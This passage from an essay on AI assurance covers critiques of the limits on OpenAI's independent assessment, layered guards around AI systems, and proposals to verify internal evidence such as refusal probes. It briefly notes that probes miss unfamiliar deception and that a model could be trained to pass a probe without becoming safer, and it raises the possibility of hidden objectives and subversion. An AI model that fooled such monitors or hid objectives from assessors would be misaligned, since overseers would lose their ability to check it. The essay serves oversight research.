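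Critics consider these terms too narrow. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised assessors "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

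Assessments made under these restrictions still have value, but their wording should reflect the restrictions. If OpenAI selects the records, Apollo can certify that it found no attempt at subversion in the records it received. It can't certify that there was no attempt unless it has reason to believe the records are complete.

### Where assurance should rest

Bloomfield and Rushby would rely as little as possible on the AI system itself. They call this the *dependability* perspective and place it at the opposite end of a spectrum from the *trustworthiness* perspective, which relies on evidence that the AI component behaves well. If the guard that checks the AI system also needs machine learning, they would add another guard behind it. For example, a self-driving car might have a learned guard that tracks other vehicles and checks the planned route, backed by a much simpler guard that brakes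 when a sensor detects something very close. Engineers would concentrate their strongest evidence on the simplest guard.

Seth and Sankarapu reply that guards and internal evidence answer different questions. Guards limit the risk as long as the arrangement around the model holds, while internal evidence concerns the model itself and might still apply if that arrangement failed. They propose a trial in which a developer would support a claim such as "the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons" with three kinds of internal evidence:

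- A probe detects when a request calls for refusal, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on examples kept back for the test.
- Disabling the components that supposedly cause refusals makes refusals much less common.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the mechanism emerged during that training.

An independent assessor would reproduce the results inside secure hardware, with a fixed amount of computing, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu think this is feasible now for probes and smaller interventions on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for all the evidence on the largest models.

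Seth and Sankarapu's trial would make internal evidence easier to check, but it would not test the claim that motivates their article, that a model has no hidden objective. They require a claim that an assessor can evaluate on a set of examples, which is possible for refusal but not for the absence of a hidden objective. Their threshold for the probe also draws on a study that achieved AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, and probes often do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of deception. They acknowledge that a developer might also train a model to pass the probe without making it safer.

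The basis for assurance can also change as a model moves from training to practical use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Practical work requires wider access to the outside world, so once people start using the model, the company relies more on its alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. This is understandable, but it means that the company relies more on alignment, the claim with the weakest evidence, as the model gains more opportunities to cause harm.

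Writing in 2025 about using AI systems for safety research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, and considers how people might combine the two. The balance can depend on the task. If an AI system produces a formal proof, a checker can determine whether it is valid, whatever the system's motives. If the system recommends a research plan whose flaws would take ten years to appear, nobody can fully judge the plan in advance, so evaluating the process matters much more.

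This suggests an order for an assessor to follow. Where a simple program can recognise the harmful action, such as an excessive payment, a gate provides the strongest assurance and needs the least knowledge of the model. Where people can recognise a mistake afterwards and correct it without serious harm, tests and samples from real use can support a limit on how often it happens. Internal evidence is most needed where the harm is severe and neither a program nor a person can reliably recognise it in the output. However, these are also the cases where researchers have the most difficulty checking whether the internal evidence is right. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such evidence may never become reliable enough, and argue that governments should in that case narrow the claims they ask developers to support.
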